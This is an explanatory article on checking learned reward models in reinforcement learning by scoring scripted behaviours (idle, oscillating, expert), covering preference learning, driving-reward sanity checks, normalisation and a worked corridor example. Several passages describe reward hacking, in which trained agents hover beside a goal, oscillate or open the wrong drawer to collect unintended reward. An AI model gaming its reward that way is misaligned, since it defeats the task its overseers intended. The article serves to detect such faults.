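# Scripted behavioural probes for checking learned rewards

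## What a learned reward is and why it is tested with fixed behaviours

A learned reward is a model that gives a numerical score to each step or episode of an agent's behaviour. Its developers fit it to human judgements, demonstrations or video, and then train an agent to score as high as it can. Scripted behavioural probes are a way to check the model before training the agent. A tester runs behaviours whose merit is already known, such as standing still or expert play, adds up the reward for each, and checks whether the good behaviours earn more than the bad ones.

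Developers use learned rewards because most tasks are hard to capture in a written formula. Unlike a video game, a kitchen task has no built-in score. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of pushing a peg into a hole using only camera pixels. This is about as simple as manipulation tasks get, but its reward usually has to be learned from data.

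### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by acting on an environment and receiving rewards. At each time step the environment is in some state (for example, the angles of a robot's joints and the positions of the objects on its table). The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. Often the agent has only a partial view of the state, such as a camera image.

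A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. For each state it gives one action, or a probability for every action available. A run of the policy leaves behind a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and one run from a starting state to an end point (the game is lost, the time is up) is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less if the designer so chooses:

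$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The return is a plain sum when $\gamma = 1$ and only the first reward when $\gamma = 0$. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when an episode could go on for ever. Neither reason for discounting matters much when an episode has a known length, so the tester can simply add up the rewards.

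Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as the average return over all the trajectories that the policy might produce. That objective does not include the task itself, so if the reward is wrong somewhere the agent can reach, training may well lead the agent there. Researchers call the result reward hacking, meaning that the agent collects high reward in ways the designers did not intend.

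### Learning a reward from preferences, demonstrations and video

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip showed the better behaviour. People could also call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them. To turn these answers into a reward, the method assumes that a clip with a higher total reward is more likely to win the comparison, according to a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

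$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$. On the right, $\hat r$ is the learned reward, a neural network that takes in an observation $o$ and an action $a$, and each sum runs over one clip. If the two clips have equal totals, the probability is one half. If the total for $\sigma^1$ is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Fitting the reward means adjusting the network until these probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with games in place of comparisons.

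The formula uses only the difference between the two totals. If two clips are the same length, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises both totals equally and changes no predicted preference. The zero point of the learned reward is so arbitrary that it can be set by convention, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the output to have a mean of zero. A total of +40 for an agent that stands still therefore means very little until it is compared with the total for another behaviour of the same length.

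Where people can perform the task themselves, developers can start from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best choice, but too many rewards meet that condition. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one, so the method needs another principle for choosing among the candidates. Even a sensible-looking candidate may depend on the wrong feature. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A reward learned from that driver could favour braking while the light is on, although the light has nothing to do with why the driver braked. A hybrid method called T-REX learns from somebody's ranking of a set of demonstrations from worse to better.

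Much of the recent work on learned rewards in robotics uses video. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys progress models, which are learned rewards that estimate from images how far a task has advanced. A typical progress model takes one or more camera frames and an instruction in words, and returns a score. The cheapest way to label training data, because it needs no human annotator, is to take recordings of successful executions and treat later frames as closer to completion. This assumes that progress keeps pace with time, but real executions stall, go backwards and start again. A model trained only on smooth successes has few examples from which to learn what a stall looks like, so some developers add reversed, truncated or mislabelled recordings to the training data.

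### Why a trained policy is an ambiguous test

The usual way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. This is appealing because the goal is a well-behaved agent. But whether the policy behaves well or badly, its behaviour is hard to interpret as evidence about the reward.

If the robot fails, the reward may be wrong, or the reward may be fine and the training algorithm may have failed to find a policy that collects it. The two cases look alike from the outside. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists other possible causes, including the choice of algorithm, the architecture of the policy network, the amount of computation, and many smaller settings. Ruling out any one of these requires another training run, and the runs are expensive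 and noisy. The same paper also points out that when people judge the finished agent, their approval is both the test and the original training data, so whatever fooled them during training may fool them again.

A robot that succeeds can still have learned the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which an agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward correctly ranks A first but ranks C above B. The agent goes to A, as it should, so nobody notices the error until A is out of reach and the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

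That example is hypothetical, but Michaud and colleagues built a working one. Their agent had to reach a goal block in one corner or another of a small grid. They gave the learned reward hand-made inputs and found that its output depended on whether a goal block was visible anywhere in the image. If none was visible, the output was close to 1, as though the agent had just reached the goal. An agent that reaches the block covers it, so the mistake never shows on ordinary episodes. When they put goal blocks in both corners, the outputs were badly wrong. Policies trained on this reward nevertheless did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in the altered grid, so someone who checked the reward only by watching these policies would have accepted it. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the grid had contained an object that wiped out the goal blocks, an agent trained on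 this reward would have gone straight to it.

A policy can also look good because of how it was trained. In preference learning, the reward and the policy usually develop together. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward and trained a new, randomly initialised policy on it. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, more practice between rounds of comparisons improved the original policy, but new policies trained on the resulting reward did worse. The researchers suspect that a well-practised policy fills the data with good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements of a new policy. The pattern did not appear in their small grid environments, so it may depend on the task. They also concede that someone who needs only one policy, for exactly the environment it was trained in, can keep that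 policy and discard the reward. The weakness matters to anyone who wants to use the reward again.

A flawed reward is hardest to spot when training on it still improves the agent. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using a learned visual reward called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot failed the task and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they trained on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed, so the fault lay with the reward, which the success rate alone would not have revealed.

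### Fixing the behaviour and examining the reward

A probe is a fixed behaviour of known merit, run or replayed only to see how the learned reward scores it, whereas the rollout method starts from the reward and observes the behaviour that results. The tester has the agent carry out the chosen behaviour, passes each step to the learned reward, and adds up the scores. No training takes place during the test, so if standing still scores higher than expert play, the tester cannot blame the training algorithm. The run also takes little enough compute to repeat for every new version of the reward, but a probe covers only behaviour that somebody thought to script.

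Other checks hold behaviour fixed too. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how similarly two rewards rank the same set of trajectories. For the paper's own method, R4, it came to between 0.60 and 0.72 on three simulated movement tasks. To compute it the researchers needed the true reward for comparison, and they used whatever trajectories had come up during training. A tester with probes can do without the true reward, because the merit of the behaviour is clear beforehand: nobody needs a formula to know that a robot told to walk should not stand still. (Methods that inspect the reward model directly, as Michaud and colleagues did, also need no trained policy.)

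The choice of behaviour determines what the tester can find out. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced VIPER, a method that trains a model to predict videos of experts and then rewards an agent according to how probable its own video is under that model. The paper plots the reward for expert and random trajectories, and the expert's reward rises once the two become distinguishable, as one would hope. But it also reports that, in one set-up, the video model assigned high likelihoods to motionless trajectories, and the policies trained on it rarely moved. Comparing expert with random behaviour would not reveal this problem, but scoring a recording of a motionless agent might have revealed it before any policy was trained.

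The word "probe" also has a related use that is easy to confuse with this one. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained agents to follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated playhouse, and evaluated them partly on what the team called "scripted probe tasks". In these tasks, a program gives an instruction, such as putting one named object next to another, and a hard-coded function detects whether the agent has completed it. On the positioning task, agents trained with the team's learned reward succeeded about twice as often as agents trained by imitation alone. These tasks script the instruction and the scoring rule to test the agent, and they do not directly measure how the learned reward would score an agent that ignored the instruction. The team also warns that its completion detectors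 are brittle and that results on these tasks do not always agree with human evaluation.

Three behaviours are the standard probes for testing a learned reward. An idle probe takes no action or holds still for the whole episode, which tests whether an agent gets reward just for being present. An oscillating probe moves back and forth between the same states without net progress, which tests whether an agent gets reward for movement that achieves nothing. An expert probe is a recording or policy that performs the task well, which tests whether competent behaviour gets more reward than the other two.

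## Choosing the test behaviours and stating the expected order

The idle, oscillating and expert probes suit many tasks, but a tester who suspects a particular fault can choose a behaviour to test for it. The tester assumes the fault is real and looks for the bad behaviour that would gain the most reward from it.

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a car that gets +1 for each step of progress and −1 for crashing. One might suspect that the crash penalty is too small compared with the reward for progress, so that a car could drive well, crash, and still end with a positive total. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes gets +3, while a car that stays parked gets 0. Nobody would choose the crash over the parked car, so the reward is wrong.

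The parked car is the comparison. A comparison behaviour should be clearly better than the suspect one, yet earn less if the fault is present. A successful drive would not work because it earns more than the crash even under the faulty reward, so the faulty reward would pass the test.

Both behaviours should also begin in the same state. Many rewards include a term for the change in some score of the state, such as closeness to the goal. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that if such a term is discounted in the right way, its sum over an endless episode depends only on the starting state. The term therefore adds the same amount to the totals of two behaviours with the same start, and their order doesn't change. If the starts differ, the order may change for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

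### The eight sanity checks

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made this kind of comparison on published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode, so the researchers wrote to the other papers' authors.

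Knox and colleagues checked hand-written rewards in eight ways. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. They suggest that the checks could also be used to partly evaluate learned rewards, but they do not work out how, so the right-hand column below is an extrapolation.

| Check | Sign of trouble in a hand-written reward | Nearest equivalent for a learned reward |
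|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a style of behaviour and not only for outcomes | Score a good performance in an unusual style |
| 2. Mismatched preference orderings | People agree that one trajectory is better, but it gets the lower return | The same comparison, using recordings |
| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | A policy with an unacceptable risk of failure scores above a safe default | Average the returns of a mixture of successes and failures |
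| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained policies misbehave in a way that the reward encourages | Score the misbehaviour with and without its bad part |
| 5. Missing attributes | The formula leaves out an outcome that people care about | Score two recordings that differ only in that outcome |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | None, since there are no separate terms to read |
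| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers tuned the reward until their agents did well | Count the versions that developers tried on the same probes |
| 8. Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the problem specification | Record the same details with the probe results |

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications failed the first check because they rewarded a style of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane.

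For the second check, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the 10 rewards (in the tenth task, a collision appeared to be impossible), and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

One of the seven came from CARLA, an open driving simulator. Its reward is 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, with deductions of 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for being entirely in the wrong lane. Knox and colleagues assumed a one-kilometre route and a crash at 60 km/h, with the car in the wrong lane:

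$$G_{\text{crash}} = 500 + 3 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501$$

The parked car gets 0 and a successful drive gets 1003. A tester who compared the successful drive only with the crash would have seen it score about 500 higher, as expected, and found nothing wrong.

These returns are estimates on paper, and some of the assumptions are debatable. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Another was for highway driving with a minimum speed of 40 km/h. Stopping there would be dangerous, so they treated the idle car as one its owner had chosen not to deploy. But most of the gaps are so large that different assumptions about speed or route length would hardly change the order.

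The two rewards that passed did badly on the third check. One of them is for crossing intersections. When the view is clear and the time limit is 20 seconds, it gives −10.1 for the crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for success. The order is right, but a real driver faces a gamble between success and a crash, and the sizes of the gaps determine which gambles the reward favours. If $p$ is the probability of success at which driving and waiting are equally good, then:

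$$-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1 - p)$$

This gives $p \approx 0.83$, so the reward ranks driving above waiting even if nearly one trip in six ends in a crash. The strictest of the nine rewards would still rank driving above staying parked for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

### Applying the comparison to a learned reward

Comparing preference orderings requires only each behaviour's total reward, so it works for a neural network as well as for a formula. But the tester can't add up the network's rewards by hand. The description "a drive that crashes halfway" was specific enough for Knox and colleagues, whereas a reward model that takes images as input needs every frame of an actual drive. It is worth scoring several recordings, because each is only one instance of the behaviour.

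Episodes of different lengths cause another problem, because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary and a crash usually ends the episode early. Suppose a learned reward gives +1 for each step of driving, 0 for each step of standing still and −100 for a crash. A car that crashes at step 50 gets −50, and a car that idles for 100 steps gets 0, which is the right order. Subtracting 2 from every step changes no predicted preference between clips of equal length, but the crash now gets −150 and the idle car −200, so the crash scores higher. The tester should either use recordings of equal length or set the zero point first and end the episodes exactly as training will.

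Risk tolerance is harder to carry over. It is easy to calculate, but people who compare clips say which one is better, not by how much. Even if everyone rejects the crash, their choices don't show how many successful trips would make up for a crash. A learned reward may well get the order right and still imply an arbitrary risk tolerance.

### Producing the probes

The easiest probe to write is a fixed sequence of actions, such as the same command at every step or alternating left and right, which takes only a few lines of code. However, the actions don't adjust to the agent's position, so small errors build up, and a robot that should move back and forth may drift into a wall. A probe that does nothing also needs care, because if the commands are motor torques, sending zeros can make a standing robot fall over.

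A simple controller, a hand-written rule that reads the state and corrects the next action, prevents the drift. Writing one takes engineering time, and the rule may need exact positions that a robot with only a camera does not have. However, the tester can then vary the behaviour by changing one number, such as how far from the target the arm stops.

For tasks that nobody can script, such as folding clothes, the tester can replay a recording. Making it takes an operator's time, but scoring it again takes almost no effort. The recording must include every input to the reward, and it is tied to one starting scene and one camera position. When a trained policy has shown some undesirable behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest making a pair by changing that trajectory just enough to remove the bad part. If the original still gets a higher reward, the reward probably has a loophole.

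A checkpoint, a copy of a policy saved partway through training, provides the clumsy, half-competent behaviour that is hard to script. McKinney and colleagues suspected that their reward models' data contained little of this behaviour. Producing a checkpoint requires a training run, though, and later checkpoints are not always better, so somebody has to watch the episodes and rank them before scoring them.

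### Writing down the expected order

The tester should write down the expected order before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to accept a surprising result. The order should rank whole episodes. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that experts typically weigh how good each action is in each state, which leads them to specify the wrong task because training maximises the cumulative reward.

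Five probes make ten pairs. For each pair the designers can say that one behaviour is better, that the two are equally good, or that they have no view. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking with the reward's, allows all three answers, so the person doesn't have to rank every pair.

Declaring a tie is different from leaving a pair out. A tie is a claim about the task, for example that two equally long routes to the same place are equally good. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives a version of the coefficient in which a tie that the reward does not reproduce pulls the score towards zero, while a pair that the person left out has no effect. Neural networks almost never give two episodes exactly the same total reward, so anyone who declares a tie should also say how close the totals must be to count as equal.

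Some pairs are harder to order than they look. Knox and colleagues describe one car service that always drops its passengers halfway and another that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward for the share of the route covered gives both the same average. For their own commutes, the researchers would prefer the service that cancels, but they suspect that a passenger's view of being dropped off early depends on where it happens and what the passenger needs to do there. An engineer who has not asked any passengers should probably leave the expected order for this pair blank.

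Engineers can set the expected order themselves for undisputed pairs (a parked car is better than a crashed one), but for the rest they need someone who knows the task, or a rule such as a traffic regulation. Knox requires the reward to match human preferences only where all the human stakeholders agree, and calls looking for mismatches of this kind the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward. For a self-driving car, the stakeholders include pedestrians, nearby residents and regulators as well as passengers. In the arrangement that Muslimani and colleagues describe, a domain expert supplies the preferences and a reinforcement learning practitioner designs the reward.

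Some evidence suggests that a written ranking helps. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between reward functions for a small simulated task in which an agent must manage hunger and thirst. When the practitioners could see how well each reward function agreed with a human ranking, their success rate at picking ones that produced good policies rose by 41%. The study was small, and the reward functions were not learned.

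### Keeping some probes out of the training data

A probe tests a learned reward only if the developers have not fitted the reward to it. Suppose an idle robot scores higher than an expert. The obvious fix is to add the idle recording to the training data with a low rank. The next version will probably score that recording low, but perhaps only because the model has learned to recognise that scene. To check whether it scores idleness low in general, the tester needs idle recordings that were never in the training data, preferably with different starting positions and poses.

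Expert probes are especially easy to contaminate, because developers with few demonstrations tend to train on all of them. They should set aside some whole episodes at the start rather than split episodes into training and test frames, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Checkpoints need the same care, because the clips people compare in preference learning often come from the policy being trained.

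A probe can lose its value even if it never enters the training data. If developers run the same ten probes on every version of the reward and keep the version that passes, they are fitting the reward to the probes by selection. Hand-written rewards have a similar problem. Knox reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners in which 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, adjusting it until the trained agent behaved well. Booth and colleagues watched experts design rewards under controlled conditions and found evidence that the rewards overfit, meaning they suited the set-up used for tuning and did worse elsewhere.

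It is therefore sensible to keep two sets of probes, one for everyday use and one that nobody runs until the reward is finished. If a reserved probe fails and the developers fix the fault, that probe joins the everyday set and the tester needs a new one to replace it. Agreement statistics also need separate test data. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* extends the coefficient from tuning rewards to learning them, and a reward trained to agree with one set of rankings needs to be tested on another.

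Yu, Wu and Ke use tests to train an agent in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*. They replace the usual reward formula with two kinds of test function that each evaluate a whole trajectory. A pass-fail test checks a requirement, and an indicative test returns a number that guides learning. For a simulated walker that has to run, the requirements cover the torso's uprightness and height and the walker's speed.

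To compare two trajectories, the method first counts the pass-fail tests each one passes. If the counts are equal, it compares results on the individual pass-fail tests, starting with those that past trajectories passed least often, and then on the indicative tests. Two trajectories that pass everything are tied. The method trains a return function on these comparisons and uses that function to derive a reward for each step. Yu and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the benchmark's hand-written rewards on simulated robot tasks, though some tasks went much worse in one variant with a different training algorithm.

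The tests here define what the reward should learn, so passing them is little evidence that they were the right tests. On the running task, the walker met the requirements for posture and height, but all three measures fluctuated more than under the hand-written reward. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a test for variation in height, which would make steadiness part of the training objective.

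## Running the probes and reading cumulative reward

Once the probes and the expected order are ready, the tester saves a copy of the learned reward and uses it for every run. In preference learning the network may still be changing, so two probes scored an hour apart could otherwise use different versions of the reward.

The copy of the reward model must include everything that affects its output. Christiano and colleagues put the outputs of several networks on a common scale, average them, and rescale the rewards to a constant standard deviation. If the code keeps updating the scaling values during the test, running the first probe changes the scores of the second. In some tasks they also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The tester should turn dropout off, or the same behaviour may score differently on each run.

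Every probe should then run from the same set of starting states. The easiest way to arrange this is to give every probe the same seeds, the numbers that initialise a program's random number generator. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used the same ten seeds (0, 1000 and so on up to 9000) for the agents and environments in one set of experiments, so that others could reproduce the results exactly. A tester who runs each probe on the same ten seeds can compare the expert with the idle agent from each starting state.

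During each run the tester logs the reward at every step, together with the state or camera frame, the action, and the reason the episode ended. The total alone would show that a probe scored too high, but not when or why. The log also gives the running total after $k$ steps:

$$S_k = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t$$

Plotting $S_k$ against $k$ gives the cumulative reward curve. This undiscounted curve is easier to read, but if training will discount later rewards, the tester should also compute the discounted return, because the agent will maximise that return.

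### Repeating the runs and reporting intervals

A fixed sequence of actions in an environment with no randomness gives the same total every time, so repeating it from the same start adds nothing. Most probes do vary with the starting position or with noise in the simulator. Because the probes share their seeds, the tester can take the difference between two probes on each seed and average the differences. With $n$ seeds, an average difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s_d$, the 95% interval is

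$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ is about 2.26 for ten seeds. Working with differences removes the variation that both probes share, such as an easy start that raises both totals. If the whole interval for expert minus idle is above zero, the expert scores higher on average. It may still score lower from a few starts, so the tester should also report how many seeds reversed the order.

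Averages can mislead even with plenty of runs. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from people. In one, an agent has to reach the centre of a grid while its observation includes irrelevant random numbers. They trained policies with the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, using 24 seeds for each setting. The mean return was higher with 50 irrelevant numbers than with 5, which on its own would suggest that the noise helped. But the runs with 5 varied much more, and the best of them did better than any with 50. The paper plots the mean, its 95% interval and the full range of returns for trained policies, and the same kind of plot works well for probe totals.

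All of this describes one frozen reward. To find out whether the training method reliably produces the right order, the developers have to train the reward several times and probe each version. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* did the repeated training, but not the probing, for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. It fitted ten reward models from ten seeds, trained policies on them, and reported the average performance with its standard error. Probing ten such models would take little more compute than probing one, since training uses most of the compute.

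### Reading the curves

The slope of a cumulative reward curve is the reward per step. An idle probe's curve can rise steadily without indicating a problem, because the reward may include a constant that every behaviour receives. The tester should therefore compare slopes between probes over the same steps.

A plateau usually means that the reward is close to zero, but it can also mean that gains and losses cancel out. *Go-Blend behavior and affect* (2021) plots cumulative reward for agents playing a video game in which the score rises passively the longer an agent plays. The random agent kept losing points by hitting obstacles, and these losses seemed to offset the passive gains almost exactly. The flat curve alone could easily suggest that the agent was getting no reward, but the step-by-step log would show both the gains and the losses.

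A jump means that one or a few steps earned a large reward. An expert probe should show one at the moment of success. If a jump appears anywhere else, the tester should look at the frames around it, since the cause may be as trivial as an arm blocking the camera's view of the object.

When two cumulative reward curves cross, the ranking of the probes depends on episode length. An idle probe that overtakes the expert at step 300 would pass a test with a 200-step limit and fail one with a 500-step limit. Only the ranking at the training limit decides whether the probe passes, but a crossing shortly after that limit is worth recording in case somebody later extends the episodes.

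The height of a curve means little by itself. This is especially true of R4, the method introduced in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, which fits the reward only to the order of human ratings. Any reward that puts the rated episodes in the right order is an equally good solution, including one with every number doubled. So if the expert gets 40 from one version of a reward and 20 from the next, the second version is not necessarily worse. In *Go-Blend behavior and affect*, agents trained on differently weighted mixtures of game score and player arousal, so the totals are not comparable across mixtures, but the shapes of the curves are.

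To compare versions, the tester can express each total relative to the idle and expert probes:

$$z = \frac{G_{\text{probe}} - G_{\text{idle}}}{G_{\text{expert}} - G_{\text{idle}}}$$

The idle probe gets 0 and the expert 1. Freire and colleagues normalise their policies' returns in much the same way, with a random policy at 0 and an optimal one at 1. If all the episodes are the same length, neither multiplying the reward by a positive number nor adding a constant to every step changes $z$. An oscillating probe at 0.1 is well below the expert, one at 0.95 is uncomfortably close, and one above 1 has failed. (If the idle probe itself scores above the expert, the denominator is negative and the formula is useless, but by then the tester has already found a fault.)

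### A worked example

In one example, the task is to reach cell 10 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10. All three probes start in cell 0, and the limit is 100 steps. The expert walks right until it reaches the goal, and the idler stays in cell 0. The oscillator walks to cell 9 and then alternates between cells 8 and 9 until it reaches the step limit. The expert is expected to rank above the other two, which can come in either order.

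Four rewards are on trial. They are plain formulas, so that the reader can check the sums, but a neural network could behave like any of them:

- Reward A gives the agent's position divided by 10 at every step, like a progress model that outputs how far the task has advanced.
- Reward B gives the change in position divided by 10.
- Reward C is reward B plus 0.05 per step.
- Reward D is reward B with the losses removed, so a step to the right earns 0.1 and a step to the left costs nothing.

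Under reward A, the expert gets 0.1 for its first step, 0.2 for its second and so on up to 1.0, which makes 5.5. The oscillator has 4.5 when it first reaches cell 9. It then spends 46 steps in cell 8 and 45 in cell 9:

$$4.5 + 46 \times 0.8 + 45 \times 0.9 = 81.8$$

The table lists two totals for the expert, one for an episode that ends at the goal and one for an episode in which the expert waits there until step 100.

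| Reward | Expert, episode ends at goal | Expert, waits at goal | Idler | Oscillator | Is the expert first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: position | 5.5 | 95.5 | 0 | 81.8 | Only if it waits |
| B: change in position | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| C: B plus 0.05 a step | 1.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 | Only if it waits |
| D: gains only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.4 | No |

Three of the four rewards fail if the episode ends at the goal, but only D fails if the expert waits. Reward B passes either way because the oscillator loses on each step back the reward it gained on the step forward.

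The expert and the oscillator do the same thing for nine steps, so their cumulative reward curves coincide up to that point under all four rewards. Under reward A, the expert's curve stops at 5.5 after step 10, and the oscillator's exceeds 5.5 on step 11. Under reward C, the idler needs 30 steps to reach the expert's 1.5, so a test with a limit of 20 steps would have ranked the idler below the expert.

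With the waiting expert, the oscillator's $z$ is 0.8 under both B and C. The two rewards differ by a constant, which cancels because the runs being compared have equal length.

### Episodes that end early

Whether rewards A and C are faulty depends on how training episodes will end. Reward A correctly scores the goal higher than any other cell. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, finishing earns 5.5 and hovering next to the goal earns 81.8, so a capable agent will probably learn to hover. Discounting would not help at the usual values of $\gamma$, which are close to 1, because hovering earns more unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.18.

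The tester should therefore run the expert both ways. If a reward fails only when the episode ends at the goal, the developers can probably keep it and change the way episodes end. If it also fails at equal lengths, as D does, they need to fix the reward itself.

Two shortcuts for handling unequal run lengths don't work, because both let D pass. One is to cut every run to the length of the shortest, which is 10 steps. By then the oscillator has taken only one step back, and the expert scores highest under all four rewards, including D, where it leads the oscillator by 1.0 to 0.9. The other is to divide each total by the number of steps, which under D gives the expert 0.1 per step and the oscillator 0.054. But training maximises the total, and the oscillator's total under D is more than five times the expert's.

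An episode can end because the agent reaches a terminal state or because a practical time limit stops the run. Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated environments, explains this distinction in its documentation page *Handling Time Limits*. The agent could have continued after a time limit, but it can collect nothing more after a terminal state, so the remaining steps count as zero. Because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, ending the episode may reward or penalise the agent in a way nobody intended.

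Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, worked through this problem for GAIL, a method that learns from demonstrations. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and rewards the agent for steps that look like the expert's. One common version never gives a negative reward. In their example of this, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to a goal, while another agent returns from the second state to the first once before going on to the goal. The step back earns almost nothing, because the expert never takes it, but the agent then repeats a step that earns well. With their reward values and a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns about 1.06 and the direct route 0.77. Another common version gives only negative rewards, so the agent does better by ending the episode as soon as it can.

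They fix this by also scoring the time after the episode ends. They add an artificial state that the agent then enters and never leaves, and they learn a reward for it from the demonstrations. In the corridor, the waiting expert's score also includes the time after the end, and 90 further steps at 1.0 each bring its total under reward A to 95.5.

A recording may lack the waiting part, because operators tend to stop the camera when the task is done. The tester can repeat the last score for the remaining steps, but should report this. If a model was trained on recordings that end at success, its training data may include very few frames of a robot standing next to a finished task, and it might score such frames lower.

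Freire and colleagues designed a pair of tests for this problem. In both, an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first test, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the second, so it should leave. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first test and did worse than random on the second. A third implementation succeeded on the second and failed on the first. Someone who ran only one test could have mistaken a fixed tendency to stay or leave for skill.

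Episodes of unequal length can also make a useless reward look good. In CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, the episode ends when the pole falls. A learned reward that gave +1 at every step would rank a skilled balancer above a clumsy one because the skilled one lasts longer. The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, warns that learning one bit, the sign of the reward, is enough to solve such tasks. It strongly recommends evaluating only on fixed-length episodes, and by default the library stops with an error if someone tries to train certain algorithms on anything else. The documentation allows exceptions, for example when the ending is trivial compared with the task, such as a robot that might fall over while solving a Rubik's cube.

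### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

With three probes, the tester can simply list which pairs came out in the right order. With a dozen there are 66 pairs, and a summary helps. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues provides one. It is a version of Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for the agreement between two rankings:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

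$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the corridor, the person has ranked two pairs. When the episode ends at the goal, the expert earns more of reward A than the idler, as it should, so $P = 1$, but less than the oscillator, so $Q = 1$. With no ties, the coefficient is 0. If the expert waits at the goal, reward A orders both pairs correctly and the coefficient is 1. If the person declared the idler and the oscillator equally bad instead of leaving that pair out, $Y_0$ would be 1, and the coefficient would be only $2/\sqrt{2 \times 3} \approx 0.82$ even with both other pairs ordered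 correctly.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car. A successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who succeeds on nine drives out of ten and crashes on the other averages 4. This driver therefore ranks above the parked car by reward, but they expect a person to prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

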